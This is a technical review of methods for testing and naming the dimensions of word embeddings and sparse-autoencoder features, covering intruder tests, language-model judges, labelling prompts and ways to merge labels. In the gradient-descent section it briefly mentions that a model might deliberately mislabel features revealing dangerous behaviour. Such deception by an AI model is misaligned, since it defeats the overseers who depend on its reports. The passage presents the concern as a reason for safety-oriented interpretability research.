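Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) controlled the items more tightly in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, a study of topic models for philosophy of science. They used intruders that were about as frequent as the topic's top words, so judges couldn't identify them by frequency. Five philosophy students judged 330 items and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.69. The students were less likely to find an intruder that was close in meaning to the top words, though the correlation was weak, at −0.15. Some topic models had closer intruders than others, which made the comparison slightly unfair.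 Adjusting for this changed the scores but not the models' ranking.

*Understanding Higher-Order Correlations* tests coherence without a judge. It divides the distance between the intruder and the top words by the distance among the top words, using the ICA vectors. A high ratio is meant to indicate a coherent axis, but the top words have similar scores on the tested axis by definition and the intruder doesn't, which raises the ratio even when no person could see a theme.

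### Musil and Mareček's experiment

Musil and Mareček compared the 512 raw coordinates of a word2vec embedding of news text with 512 ICA components of the same embedding. They tested both poles of each coordinate and component, which gave 1,024 poles per method. Three people judged one item per pole, made up of the pole's four top words and an intruder.

Musil and Mareček then gave the test to GPT-3.5, with some changes. They drew the four words at random from the pole's top 20, made five such items per pole, and added PCA components to the comparison. They asked the model which word didn't fit and told it to answer with one word. GPT-3.5 had a position bias, meaning it chose words at some places in the list more often than at others. They therefore asked every item five times, rotating the words so that the intruder appeared once in each position. The model passed an item if it found the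 intruder at least three times out of five.

The table gives the number of poles, out of 1,024, at which each judge found the intruder.

| Judge | Raw coordinates | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 317.3 (31%) | not tested | 425.6 (42%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 291.5 (28%) | 273.7 (27%) | 467.1 (46%) |
| GPT-4 | 273 (27%) | not tested | 524 (51%) |

ICA did best with every judge. The GPT-3.5 results had standard deviations of only 6 to 12 poles across the five sets of items, so the choice of words doesn't explain the gap of about 175 poles between ICA and raw coordinates. Musil and Mareček say they tried only a limited number of examples with GPT-4, and they report no standard deviation for it, so the figure of 524 deserves less weight than the others.

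All three people found the intruder at 190 ICA poles but only 90 raw ones. They all chose the same wrong word at 82 ICA poles and 120 raw ones. So on the raw coordinates, they agreed on a genuine top word more often than on the intruder, much as the workers had with "taxis".

Three people guessing independently at random would all pick the intruder at about 1,024 × 0.2³ ≈ 8 poles. They would all pick the same wrong word at about 33, because each pole has four wrong words. Musil and Mareček give 8.1 as the baseline for both, which is too low for the wrong words. The observed 120 agreements on a wrong word are still far more than 33, so many of the mistakes weren't random guesses.

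Even a perfect judge should score only about 50 per cent, or 512 of the 1,024 poles, because the test covers both poles of each ICA component and most components have a theme at only one. GPT-3.5's successes fit this explanation. It tended to find the intruder at poles that were the strongest pole for a large share of the vocabulary, with a correlation of 0.65.

### What a judge could score by guessing

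Musil and Mareček give 20 per cent, or 204.8 poles, as the chance level. This is correct for the human participants, who chose one word out of five and answered once. If each person either recognised the theme or guessed at random, the scores correspond to about 276 recognised themes for ICA and 141 for the raw coordinates. On that assumption, ICA's lead is larger than the 11 percentage points in the table.

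The model had to be right three times out of five, which changes the calculation. If it made a fresh random guess each time, its chance of passing would be

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{5-k} = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 \approx 0.058$$

or 5.8 per cent. A model need not guess like that, though. The table shows three ways of answering without any idea of the theme.

| How the judge answers | Right on a single question | Passes three of five | Expected passes in 1,024 |
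|---|---|---|---|
| A new random word each time | 20% | 5.8% | 59 |
| Always the word in the same position | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Always the same word, wherever it stands | 20% | 20% | 205 |

A judge that always picks the first word is right in exactly one of the five rotations, so it never gets the three correct answers needed to pass. A judge that picks the same odd-looking word every time passes when that word happens to be the intruder, which is one time in five. No way of guessing can do better, because only one of the five words can get three or more of the five answers. The printed baseline of 20 per cent is therefore the upper limit for a guessing model, and its true chance level is between 0 and 20 per cent. GPT-3.5's 28 per cent on raw coordinates is above that range, so a few of those coordinates probably do have themes.

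Guessing also raises the maximum a little. A judge that recognised all 512 themes and guessed independently on the other poles would pass about 542, and the most favourable kind of guessing would raise that to 614. GPT-4's total of 524 is therefore possible, even though it is more than half of the poles.

This result is harder to reconcile with Musil and Mareček's count of about 361 one-sided components. If only those had a theme, a perfect judge would pass between 361 and 494 poles, depending on how it guessed on the rest. GPT-4 passed more than 494. Perhaps some of the components they suspected were noise do have themes, or perhaps GPT-4 found some intruders by other clues, such as spelling.

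Anyone repeating the test can measure the chance level directly by giving the judge sets of five random words, choosing one word in each set as the intruder, and counting how often the judge picks that word.

### Equal totals can hide disagreement

GPT-3.5 and the people reached similar totals, but the people were shown each pole's top four words, while the model was given four drawn from the top 20. Musil and Mareček also don't compare the two item by item, so the similar totals don't show how often they agreed. Two judges who each get 70 items out of 100 right could still disagree on as many as 60 if they make their mistakes on different items.

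In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the intrusion test on 300 topics from topic models. People had already taken the test, giving 26 answers per topic. They found 71.2 per cent of the intruders, and ChatGPT found 72.2 per cent. But across topics, ChatGPT's results correlated with people's at only 0.36, while groups of people correlated with one another at 0.64. A simple measure of how often the top words occur together correlated slightly better with people's results, at 0.40.

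ChatGPT agreed with people much more closely when Stammbach and colleagues removed the intruder and asked it to rate how related the top words were, from 1 to 3. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, compared with 0.65 between groups of people. One plausible reason is that a rating doesn't depend on which intruder was chosen. But ratings have no right answer, so there is no chance level to compare them with. It seems sensible to use both tests.

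Researchers still use the intrusion test with a language model as judge. Denley, Nicol and Chantler (2026), in *Similar but Not Redundant*, ran it with GPT-4o on topic models with up to 320 topics, and cite Stammbach and colleagues for the claim that language models approach human accuracy. That is true of overall accuracy, which may be enough for comparing whole topic models, as Denley and colleagues do. But overall accuracy is a weak basis for deciding which individual topics, or which poles of an embedding, to keep.

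Models and people can agree much more closely. Paulo and Belrose ran a version of the test on 56 SAE features, using passages instead of words. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human scores, about as high as the 0.87 between two people on a smaller set. Paulo and Belrose did the human judging themselves, so the judges were unusually well informed. Claude's scores were mostly lower than theirs, which suggests that it missed real patterns more often than it found false ones. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 27 per cent of the time, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

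The number of items may explain part of the difference from the topic-model result. The result on a single item depends heavily on which words it contains. Claude answered 50 items per feature and the people usually answered 10 to 20, so each feature got a fairly precise score.

Using several items per pole also makes it less likely that a pole with no theme will pass by chance. Suppose a judge has a 20 per cent chance of passing each item at such a pole. With one item per pole, about one in five of these poles would pass. With five items and a requirement to pass at least four, about 0.7 per cent would. This assumes that the five results are independent, so the items should have different intruders and, as far as possible, different top words.

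Comparing a model with each person in turn would give the best evidence that it can replace people. *ProxAnn* (2025) does this for a related task, judging how well documents fit a topic. It estimates the probability that the model is at least as reliable as a human annotator, using a statistical test that works with as few as three annotators. Musil and Mareček had three, so the same comparison would be possible for identifying intruders if the people and the model saw the same items.

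### Newer judges and surface clues

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on static embeddings with a newer model. In *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024), Musil and Mareček cite their earlier intrusion results and go straight to naming components with GPT-4o. Liu and Han relied on human labellers for their ICA components.

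The most useful recent evidence comes from work on Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested the model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They showed the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four stretches of protein on which a feature was active and one on which it wasn't, with the relevant amino acids highlighted.

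The judge's accuracy depended most on how long its answer could be. On 20 control features that each responded to a single known amino acid, Claude was right 17 per cent of the time when limited to 16 tokens and 97 per cent of the time when limited to 512. Changing the wording of the prompt made much less difference, with accuracy between 85 and 97 per cent. Musil and Mareček told GPT-3.5 to answer in one word, so their scores may understate what even that model could have done. Similar controls would be useful for word embeddings, since a few poles with an obvious theme, such as months or countries, would show whether the test works at all.

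The most worrying result in Jedryszek and Crook's test is that Claude, the judge, did no better than a simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids. The rule was right in 36.3 per cent of 5,640 trials and Claude in 34.3 per cent. Of the 17 features that passed with Claude as judge, 16 also passed with the rule. Claude may therefore have been relying on the amino acids too, perhaps because the prompt told it to start from them. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders that match the other examples on the obvious property, so that the judge has to find another difference.

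Word lists have similar shortcuts, including capital letters, hyphens, foreign spellings and rarity. The top words of one of Musil and Mareček's components include abbreviations for members of the US Congress, such as "R-Mich", "D-Pa", "R-Calif" and "D-Ohio". A judge could spot almost any intruder in that list from the punctuation alone. Using intruders similar in form and frequency to the top words would make the test harder and the result more meaningful.

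A judge can also pass the test by noticing a broader theme than the real one. The component for famous people called David includes "Copperfield", "Archuleta", "Beckham" and "Letterman". If the intruder is "subsidy", a judge can find it just by noticing that the other four are surnames. If it is "Spielberg", the judge has to know their first names. Even then, the judge has only picked out the intruder, and a labeller still has to work out whether the theme is surnames, celebrities or people called David.

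## Asking a language model for the label

Once a pole has passed the intrusion test, its top words can go to a labeller. Even a short prompt involves choices, some of which make the label broader or narrower. Most of the evidence about these choices comes from studies of neurons and SAE features.

### How much the prompt matters

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues varied the labelling prompt for more than 500 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels, except where the table lists another model. It was shown 32-token passages with the activating tokens marked. A scorer then used the label to judge whether new passages would activate the feature, or whether the tokens marked in them were the ones that activated it. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either test. The table shows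 median scores across features.

| Prompt or labeller | Whole passages | Marked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 20 examples | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 40 examples | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 60 examples | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Only the strongest examples | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Examples from every level of activation | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| No activation values shown | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 0.73 | 0.76 |
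| Llama 3.1 8B as labeller | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as labeller | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A person as labeller (100 features) | 0.74 | 0.75 |

These differences are small compared with those between features. With 40 examples, the middle half of the features scored between 0.63 and 0.85 on whole passages. Finding a better direction will probably help more than improving the prompt.

The choice of labeller matters most among weaker models. Llama 3.1 8B did clearly worse than the 70B version, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as the human labeller. On a harder test, in which the scorer had to predict how strongly each token activates the feature, the human labels scored 0.36 and Claude's 0.30. These models are old now, and a current one might do better.

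Having Llama reason before answering made little difference and took much longer. That may not hold for newer models trained to reason. Jedryszek and Crook's judge became far more accurate when it was allowed a longer answer, although finding an intruder is a different task from naming a theme.

Different labels can also get similar scores. In their survey of this field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) warn that a label's wording depends heavily on the prompt and the labeller, and that labels are often too broad. It's worth running any prompt several times before relying on its answer.

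### Which words to show

Fifteen to thirty words per pole seems reasonable. A word carries less information than a passage, which is a reason to show more of them, but a narrow theme may have few relevant words. The component for famous people called David may have only a few dozen, and everything ranked below them is noise. One can stop where the scores level off. It also helps to withhold some of the top words from the labeller, so that the label can be tested fairly on words it hasn't seen.

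Each pole should have its own prompt, because a model given both word lists at once may invent a contrast between unrelated themes. If both poles get clear labels, a further prompt can test whether the labels form a scale.

Showing the model only the most extreme examples tends to make the label narrow. For one SAE feature in the study by Paulo and colleagues, the strongest passages led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A sample from every level of activation led to a label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the score on whole passages rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest passages gave a label about food, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample obscured that theme and gave a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

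The wider samples did slightly better on average, but the test favoured them because Paulo and colleagues drew their activating test passages evenly from ten levels of activation. A label that fitted only the most strongly activating passages would therefore score lower. A wider sample is less useful for someone who mainly wants to know what the extreme words have in common.

The advice also needs adjusting for word embeddings. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most text, so sampling from "every level" covers only passages where it is active. On an ICA component, nearly every word has a nonzero score, and most of those scores are noise, so a sample from the whole vocabulary would obscure the theme. It's safer to sample only from words that score at least three standard deviations above the average. If scores followed a bell curve, only about 67 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would score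 that high, so if a component has 500, most of them are probably not there by chance.

Words with scores near zero can help too, but only if they are close to the theme. A near-zero score for "sparrow" helps a labeller choose between "animals" and "mammals", but one for "hammer" doesn't, because a hammer is neither. One can find such words by taking the nearest neighbours of the top words in the full embedding and keeping those that score near zero on the direction. The top words of other directions are easier to collect, but most are too far from the theme to narrow the label.

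### How to show them and what to ask for

The best-known prompt format comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). It puts each token of a passage on its own line, followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) compared that format with four simpler ones on neurons from GPT-2. The simplest gave the plain passages and a list of the most active tokens, and cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

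Five of the authors then rated the labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. With GPT-3.5 as the labeller, the average rating rose from 3.49 for the original format to 4.31 for the simplest one. With GPT-4, the two formats were almost equal, at 4.37 and 4.40. Including the numbers therefore seems to make little difference with a capable labeller. For a word list, sorting the words by score should be enough, unless the scores drop sharply partway down.

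Prompts also differ in the length of answer they request. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a later version of the Bills prompt that asks for a single sentence and tells the model not to list example words. Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, uses another version, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, which since May 2025 has asked for more concise answers without openings like "phrases related to". Sato and colleagues ask for one word.

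For word embeddings, a label of up to five words seems a good compromise. One word can't express "people called David", while a sentence leaves room for "often", "sometimes" and "or", which make a label fit almost anything. The method of comparing labels can make this problem worse. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) instructs its judge to let a description win if at least one of its themes explains the example, and not to penalise it for the others, so adding themes can only help a description.

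Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, describe features in a structured language instead of free text. Their descriptions were as accurate as free-text ones, but shorter and more consistent. In a simple version for word lists, the labeller could first state whether the words share a meaning, a grammatical form or a spelling, and then name what they share.

The prompt should also allow the answer "no category", as Sato and colleagues' does. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports a test in which the labeller, Gemini 1.5 Pro, still produced descriptions when given groups of unrelated sentences with random words highlighted. Letting the labeller decline may not be enough, so it's worth running the same controls as for the intrusion test (random lists and lists with an obvious theme) and counting how often it declines each kind.

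### A worked example

Musil and Mareček print the top 15 words of two components from their fiction embedding, which they named "sound" and "animals". A full prompt for the sound component might look like this:

> These 15 words from a word embedding are listed from highest to lowest score on one direction: rumble, booming, roar, wail, sound, murmur, shouts, cries, louder, shrill, screams, noises, muffled, voices, howl. These words score close to zero on the same direction: glare, glimmer, stench, perfume, gesture, stare. Find the narrowest category that fits at least 12 of the first 15 words and none of the others. The words may share a meaning, a topic, a grammatical form or a spelling. Think it through, then give the category on the last line as a phrase of one to five words. Don't list examples, and don't begin with "words related to". If no category fits, write "no category".

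The six contrast words are an invented example. They relate to sights, smells and gestures, so they rule out broad labels such as "things one perceives" but not "sounds".

The animal list is cats, predators, rats, predator, lions, fox, rabbits, bears, wolves, lion, deer, dogs, mice, tigers, cat. The next table shows how the label for either component could change with the evidence. The near-zero words and the labels are invented examples, not model output.

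| Top words shown | Near-zero words shown | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| rumble, booming, roar, wail | none | loud noises |
| All 15 sound words | none | sounds |
| All 15 sound words | melody, violin, click, clink | cries and rumbles |
| All 15 animal words | none | animals |
| All 15 animal words | sparrow, trout, beetle | mammals |

"Loud noises" fits the first four sound words but not "murmur" and "muffled" further down the list. "Cries and rumbles" looks too narrow, because musical sounds and clicks probably don't score near zero. When Musil and Mareček multiplied each word's score on the sound component by its score on a component about playing, the highest products included "melody", "flute" and "violin". With a component about doors, they included "click", "creak" and "thud". A high product normally requires a positive score on both components, so "sounds" looks like the better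 label.

The label for the animal component is less clear. Apart from "predator" and "predators", all of its top words name mammals, so "mammals" fits the list as well as "animals" does. But the words with the highest products of sound and animal scores include "crickets", "chirping" and "buzzing", which suggests that insects and birds also score above zero on the animal component. Looking up the scores of "sparrow", "trout" and "beetle" would help settle the question.

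### Labellers that test their own labels

A language model can do this kind of checking itself if it has access to the scores. OpenAI's summary of the work by Bills and colleagues reports that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on how the neuron responded. Newer systems repeat this in a loop and are often called agentic because the model selects what to test next.

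*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 to propose several explanations of an SAE feature from the ten passages that activate it most strongly. GPT-5 then writes test sentences and accepts, rejects or revises each explanation based on how strongly they activate the feature. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". A list of the strongest examples is unlikely to have shown this, because it leaves out words that don't activate the feature.

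Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with Neuronpedia's on 120 features from three models, ten from each of 12 layers, four per model. They had a model write new sentences from each label and counted how many activated the feature to at least half its highest known level. Averaged over the layers, the share was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. The gain is large, but SAGE performs almost the same task while revising its labels. On a second test, which correlated predicted with actual activations on held-out text, the gain was smaller, from an average of 0.64 to 0.71.

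*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes another system, which tests each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that shouldn't. One feature's first label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. The revised label was about informal French in that setting, which the first label had left out.

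Their overall result is less convincing. They ranked each one-shot label against up to four revisions, using seven measures. A revision came first for 83 per cent of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64 per cent with GPT-4o mini. But if all five labels were equally good, one of the four revisions would still come first 80 per cent of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label came first 37 per cent of the time, nearly twice the 20 per cent expected if the labels were equally good. These rankings therefore don't show that revision usually improves a label, though the French example shows that it can fix a bad one.

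A loop of this kind would take much less computation for a static embedding, where every word already has a fixed score. The labeller could propose "mammals", name 20 words that should score high and 20 similar ones that shouldn't, look up their scores, and revise the label. The loop must exclude the words set aside for the final test, or the labeller will gradually fit the label to them.

### More than one label

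Some directions respond to several unrelated things, so a single label for one of them has to be vague or incomplete. PRISM collects 1,000 passages from the top one per cent of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups by similarity, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro label each group from its 20 strongest passages.

PRISM scores a label by comparing the neuron's activations on new texts written to fit the label with its activations on ordinary text, where a score of 0.5 is chance. On neurons from GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85 on average, against 0.64 for the single labels from Bills and colleagues. But picking the best of five gives PRISM a large advantage. The average over all five labels was 0.65, and the best of five still scored 0.68 when the groups contained random sentences. This makes 0.68 a better baseline than 0.64 for judging the method. On SAE features, the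 best of five did no better than a competing method that gives each feature one label.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) start with one broad explanation of a neuron, split it into separate conditions, group the similar ones, and revise a label for each group. They found an average of about 2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, depending on the model and layer. Revision raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, with little further gain after five rounds.

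The same approach would work on a word embedding, with a pole's top 200 words grouped by their full vectors. The number of groups isn't necessarily the number of themes, though, because a program set to make five groups will always make five. The animal component might split into cats, dogs, rodents, deer and bears, but "animals" would still be the better label. If the groups are unrelated, as they are on many raw coordinates, rotating the axes is probably better than adding labels.

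### Finding a label by gradient descent

A language model can also help find a label without writing one. In *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, Schulz and Fallows (2025) use Llama 3 8B only to determine whether a given word in a sentence is an example of a given concept. A separate calculation searches for the concept that makes these answers match the feature.

The search starts with a mixture of all the tokens in Llama's vocabulary, in which token $i$ has probability $p_i$. The program averages the tokens' input vectors using these probabilities as weights, and puts the result where the concept's name would go in the question. It then changes the probabilities in small steps, each time in the direction that most reduces

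$$L = L_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{ent}} L_{\text{ent}} + \lambda_{\text{kl}} L_{\text{kl}}$$

The three terms are

$$L_{\text{acc}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\big[f_t \log m_t + (1-f_t)\log(1-m_t)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{ent}} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i \qquad\qquad L_{\text{kl}} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $f_t$ is 1 if the feature is active on word $t$ and 0 if it isn't, and $m_t$ is the probability Llama gives to the answer "yes". The accuracy term is small when the answers match the feature. The entropy term is zero when one token has all the probability, so it pushes the mixture towards a single readable token. The last term penalises each token $i$ to which Llama gives a low probability $q_i$ at that point in the question. The two $\lambda$ values weight the second and third terms.

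Schulz and Fallows tried this on artificial features whose meaning they knew. A feature for animals led to "animal" after about 500 steps, and one for numbers led to "number". A feature for Chinese text led to the Chinese word for "Chinese", although the question was in English. A feature for mammals led to "mamm", which a reader has to complete.

An earlier attempt to label the mammal feature produced "animal" because the training text contained few animals that weren't mammals, so the broader label was almost as accurate. Adding more non-mammals fixed this. Contrast words in an ordinary prompt matter for the same reason. For a palindrome feature, the result was the token "a", because Llama couldn't recognise palindromes even when it had the right label.

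Schulz and Fallows describe the method as a proof of concept. It can produce only one-token labels, and each feature needs its own settings and a separate search that takes a fair amount of computation. They also doubt that it will beat simply asking a model, given how fast models are improving. They see it as mainly useful for safety research, where a model might deliberately give misleading labels to features that reveal dangerous behaviour. But the search still depends on the model answering the yes-or-no questions honestly.

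## Combining labels from several models

Five models shown the same word list may give five different labels. Often only the wording differs, but some labels are broader than others, and now and then one is wrong. Merging the labels can remove these occasional mistakes. Treating agreement as a sign that a label is right is riskier, because models given the same words and trained on much the same text tend to make the same mistakes.

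Nobody seems to have published a study that merges several models' labels for the dimensions of a word embedding. The closest is Sassenhagen and Fiebach's procedure, in which three linguists ranked one another's proposed labels. Most of the evidence comes from labels for other things, such as groups of images, scientific papers or cells, and from multiple-choice tests given to models.

### Five ways to merge

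Musil and Mareček's sound component has top words such as "rumble", "roar", "murmur", "screams" and "howl". Suppose five models label it "sounds", "noises and voices", "sensory experience", "screams and shouts" and "stormy weather". The third label is too broad, the fourth is too narrow and the last is an outlier.

Several merging methods start by giving each label a vector. A text-embedding model does this for whole phrases, so phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. The table shows the cosine similarity of each pair of labels. The labels and numbers are invented.

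| Label | Sounds | Noises and voices | Sensory experience | Screams and shouts | Stormy weather | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | – | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Noises and voices | 0.84 | – | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Sensory experience | 0.68 | 0.56 | – | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Screams and shouts | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.44 | – | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Stormy weather | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | – | 0.39 |

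The simplest method is to keep the label with the highest average similarity to the others, which here is "sounds", at 0.66. The result is always a phrase that some model proposed, and one bad label has little influence on it. Bad labels have more influence if we average the five label vectors and look for a phrase near the average. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show in *RoPoLL* that when a panel of models gives scores, a single faulty judge can bias the average without limit. Label vectors have length one, which limits the bias, but each outlier still pulls the average towards itself.

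A second method groups similar labels and keeps the largest group. With a similarity cut-off of 0.70, "sounds", "noises and voices" and "screams and shouts" form a group of three, and the method discards the other two labels. The most central label in the group is "noises and voices", with an average similarity of 0.80, against 0.78 for "sounds". "Sounds" was the most central before only because it was closer to the overly broad "sensory experience". If the cut-off is lowered to 0.65, "sensory experience" joins the group through its link with "sounds", and "sounds" is again the most central label.

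Another model can also write a summary label that combines good parts of several proposals, which no selection method can do. But if the prompt contains only the five labels, the model may try to cover them all with something like "sounds and stormy weather". The prompt should also include the top words and say that labels that don't fit them can be ignored.

In a variation on this, the models discuss their answers. Biologists sort cells into groups by which genes are active, then name each group from its most distinctive genes, much as one names a direction from its top words. In *Large Language Model Consensus Substantially Improves the Cell Type Annotation Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and Chen, 2026), several models named such groups and discussed them until they reached a consensus. Their average accuracy over 50 data sets was 77.3 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent for the best earlier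 method. Better models or prompts may account for some of this large gain, because the comparison is with a different method. According to *Why Choose Consensus?*, a guide to the same approach, the models skip the discussion when they already agree, and the program flags disputed groups for an expert.

The fourth method maps each label to a fixed list of categories and counts votes. If the list includes sound, perception and weather, the five labels give sound three votes and the other two categories one each. Zhang and Ji (2025), in *LLM-based cell type annotation harmonization across single-cell studies using GCTHarmony*, use a text-embedding model to map free-text cell names to standard terms, then reconcile names given at different levels of detail. Reconciling the labels in the same way would help here. If the list places sound under perception, "sensory experience" is compatible with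 "sounds" and need not count as a vote against it. One could then choose the narrowest category that still has a majority, in this case "sound".

Biology has standard lists of cell types, but there is no comparable list for the themes of word embeddings. A fixed list also has the same weakness as Şenel and colleagues' method, since a category missing from the list can't be chosen. A list that is too fine can split the vote. If it had separate entries for noises, voices and cries, three labels that broadly agree might be assigned to three different categories.

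The last method keeps the candidate label that best predicts the scores of words the labellers weren't shown. "Sounds" would probably do well, because "melody" and "click" seem to score high on this component and the narrower labels don't cover them. This method can also choose a label unlike the others if it fits the words, whereas the other methods tend to discard it. The chosen label then has to be tested on different words, because these were used to select it.

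*Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar check, which needs less computation, to groups of documents. One model proposes several phrases, and the program ranks them by how close their vectors are to the average vector of the group's documents. For a word embedding, one could compare each label with the average vector of the dimension's top words. This favors labels on the right subject but can't show where the theme ends, so it is a weaker check than testing predictions.

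Choosing by prediction takes little computation in a static embedding and should be the default. The other methods are still useful for cutting a long list of candidates to a few. Comparing the chosen labels across directions is also worthwhile with any method, since two directions that are both labelled "people" need narrower labels. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) had their program generate a new label whenever two groups of papers got the same one, or when a label was at least as close to another group's description as to its own. Merging makes such clashes more likely, because it tends to produce safe, general phrases.

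### Measuring agreement

If the labels come from a fixed list, measuring agreement is easy. In the example, three votes out of five is a consensus of 60 per cent. *Why Choose Consensus?* also uses entropy, which is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of votes for category $c$. It is zero when all the models agree and about 2.32 when all five choose differently. The split of three, one and one gives 1.37.

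Comparing free-text labels requires a measure of how close two phrases are, usually cosine similarity. The ten similarities in the table average 0.56, which is meaningful only when compared with the similarity of labels for different directions. Some text-embedding models give almost any two short phrases a fairly high similarity, and labels written in the same format look alike whatever they describe.

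Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, explain how to include this baseline in a single number, Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between labels for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between labels for different items. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when labels for the same item are no closer than labels for different ones. If distance is one minus the cosine, $D_o$ in the example is 0.44. Suppose labels for different directions have an average cosine of 0.35. Then $D_e$ is 0.65, and alpha for this direction is $1 - 0.44/0.65 \approx 0.32$. Without "stormy weather", alpha rises to 0.49.

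Alpha has no standard threshold for good agreement. Braylan and colleagues note that an acceptable level varies greatly with the task and the measure of distance. They suggest also reporting the share of distances between labels for the same item that are clearly smaller than chance would produce. This share is easier to interpret than alpha.

To compare labels from models A and B, a fair baseline should pair A's label for one direction with B's label for another, using the same prompt. A stricter baseline pairs each direction with its closest neighbours. This is harder to beat because neighbouring directions tend to have similar labels. For example, a label about baking is closer to one about meat than to one about law.

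Word embeddings tend to give opposites such as "loud" and "quiet" similar vectors, and some text-embedding models may do much the same. Two labels could therefore have a high similarity even though they describe opposite poles. A language model can compare the meanings instead. *Benchmarking cell type annotation in spatial transcriptomics* used GPT-4o to decide which free-text cell names corresponded to which reference names. But GPT-4o was also one of the two models that wrote the free-text names, so a third model would have been more neutral.

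### How much labellers agree

*A data-driven investigation of human action representations* (Dima, Hebart and Isik, 2023) measured agreement between people against a proper baseline. In two experiments, participants had arranged short videos of everyday actions by similarity, and a program extracted 19 dimensions from the arrangements. For each dimension, new participants (51 per experiment) saw the eight highest- and eight lowest-scoring videos and suggested up to three labels.

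Dima and colleagues turned the labels into vectors with fastText and measured the straight-line distance between them. They counted two labels as related if their distance was among the smallest tenth, and estimated the chance level from how often labels for different dimensions counted as related. The average proportion of participants who agreed on a dimension's top label was 0.50 in one experiment and 0.34 in the other. Labels were consistent for most dimensions, including eating, nature and work, but even when a dimension had a recognisable theme, many people usually chose something else. Several models that gave nearly the same label would therefore agree more than people usually do.

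Models seem to agree closely on labels. In *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) sorted 28,000 AI-generated images into 121 "visual prototypes", or groups of similar scenes. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, gave each prototype a detailed label, such as "adult man in a suit sitting at a desk in an office", and a broader one, such as "office work". The researchers then repeated the labelling with two other models and compared their labels with the originals.

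| Model | Mean cosine similarity, detailed labels | Adjusted Rand index, broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.89 | 0.81 |

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues read the similarities as strong agreement, but they don't report how similar the labels for different prototypes are. Those labels could also be similar, because the prompt asked for a set format and gave an example. "Adult woman in a dress sitting at a desk in a library" would probably look quite similar to the office label, though it describes another scene.

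The figures for the broad labels are more convincing. The adjusted Rand index compares two ways of sorting the same items into groups. It counts the pairs of items that both sortings put together, then corrects for the number expected by chance, so random sorting scores about 0 and identical sorting scores 1. The index ignores the wording of the labels, so if one model labels five prototypes "office work" and another labels the same five "desk job", they agree perfectly. Someone labelling a word embedding could ask each model for a broad category as well as a specific label, then use the index to check whether the models group the same directions together.

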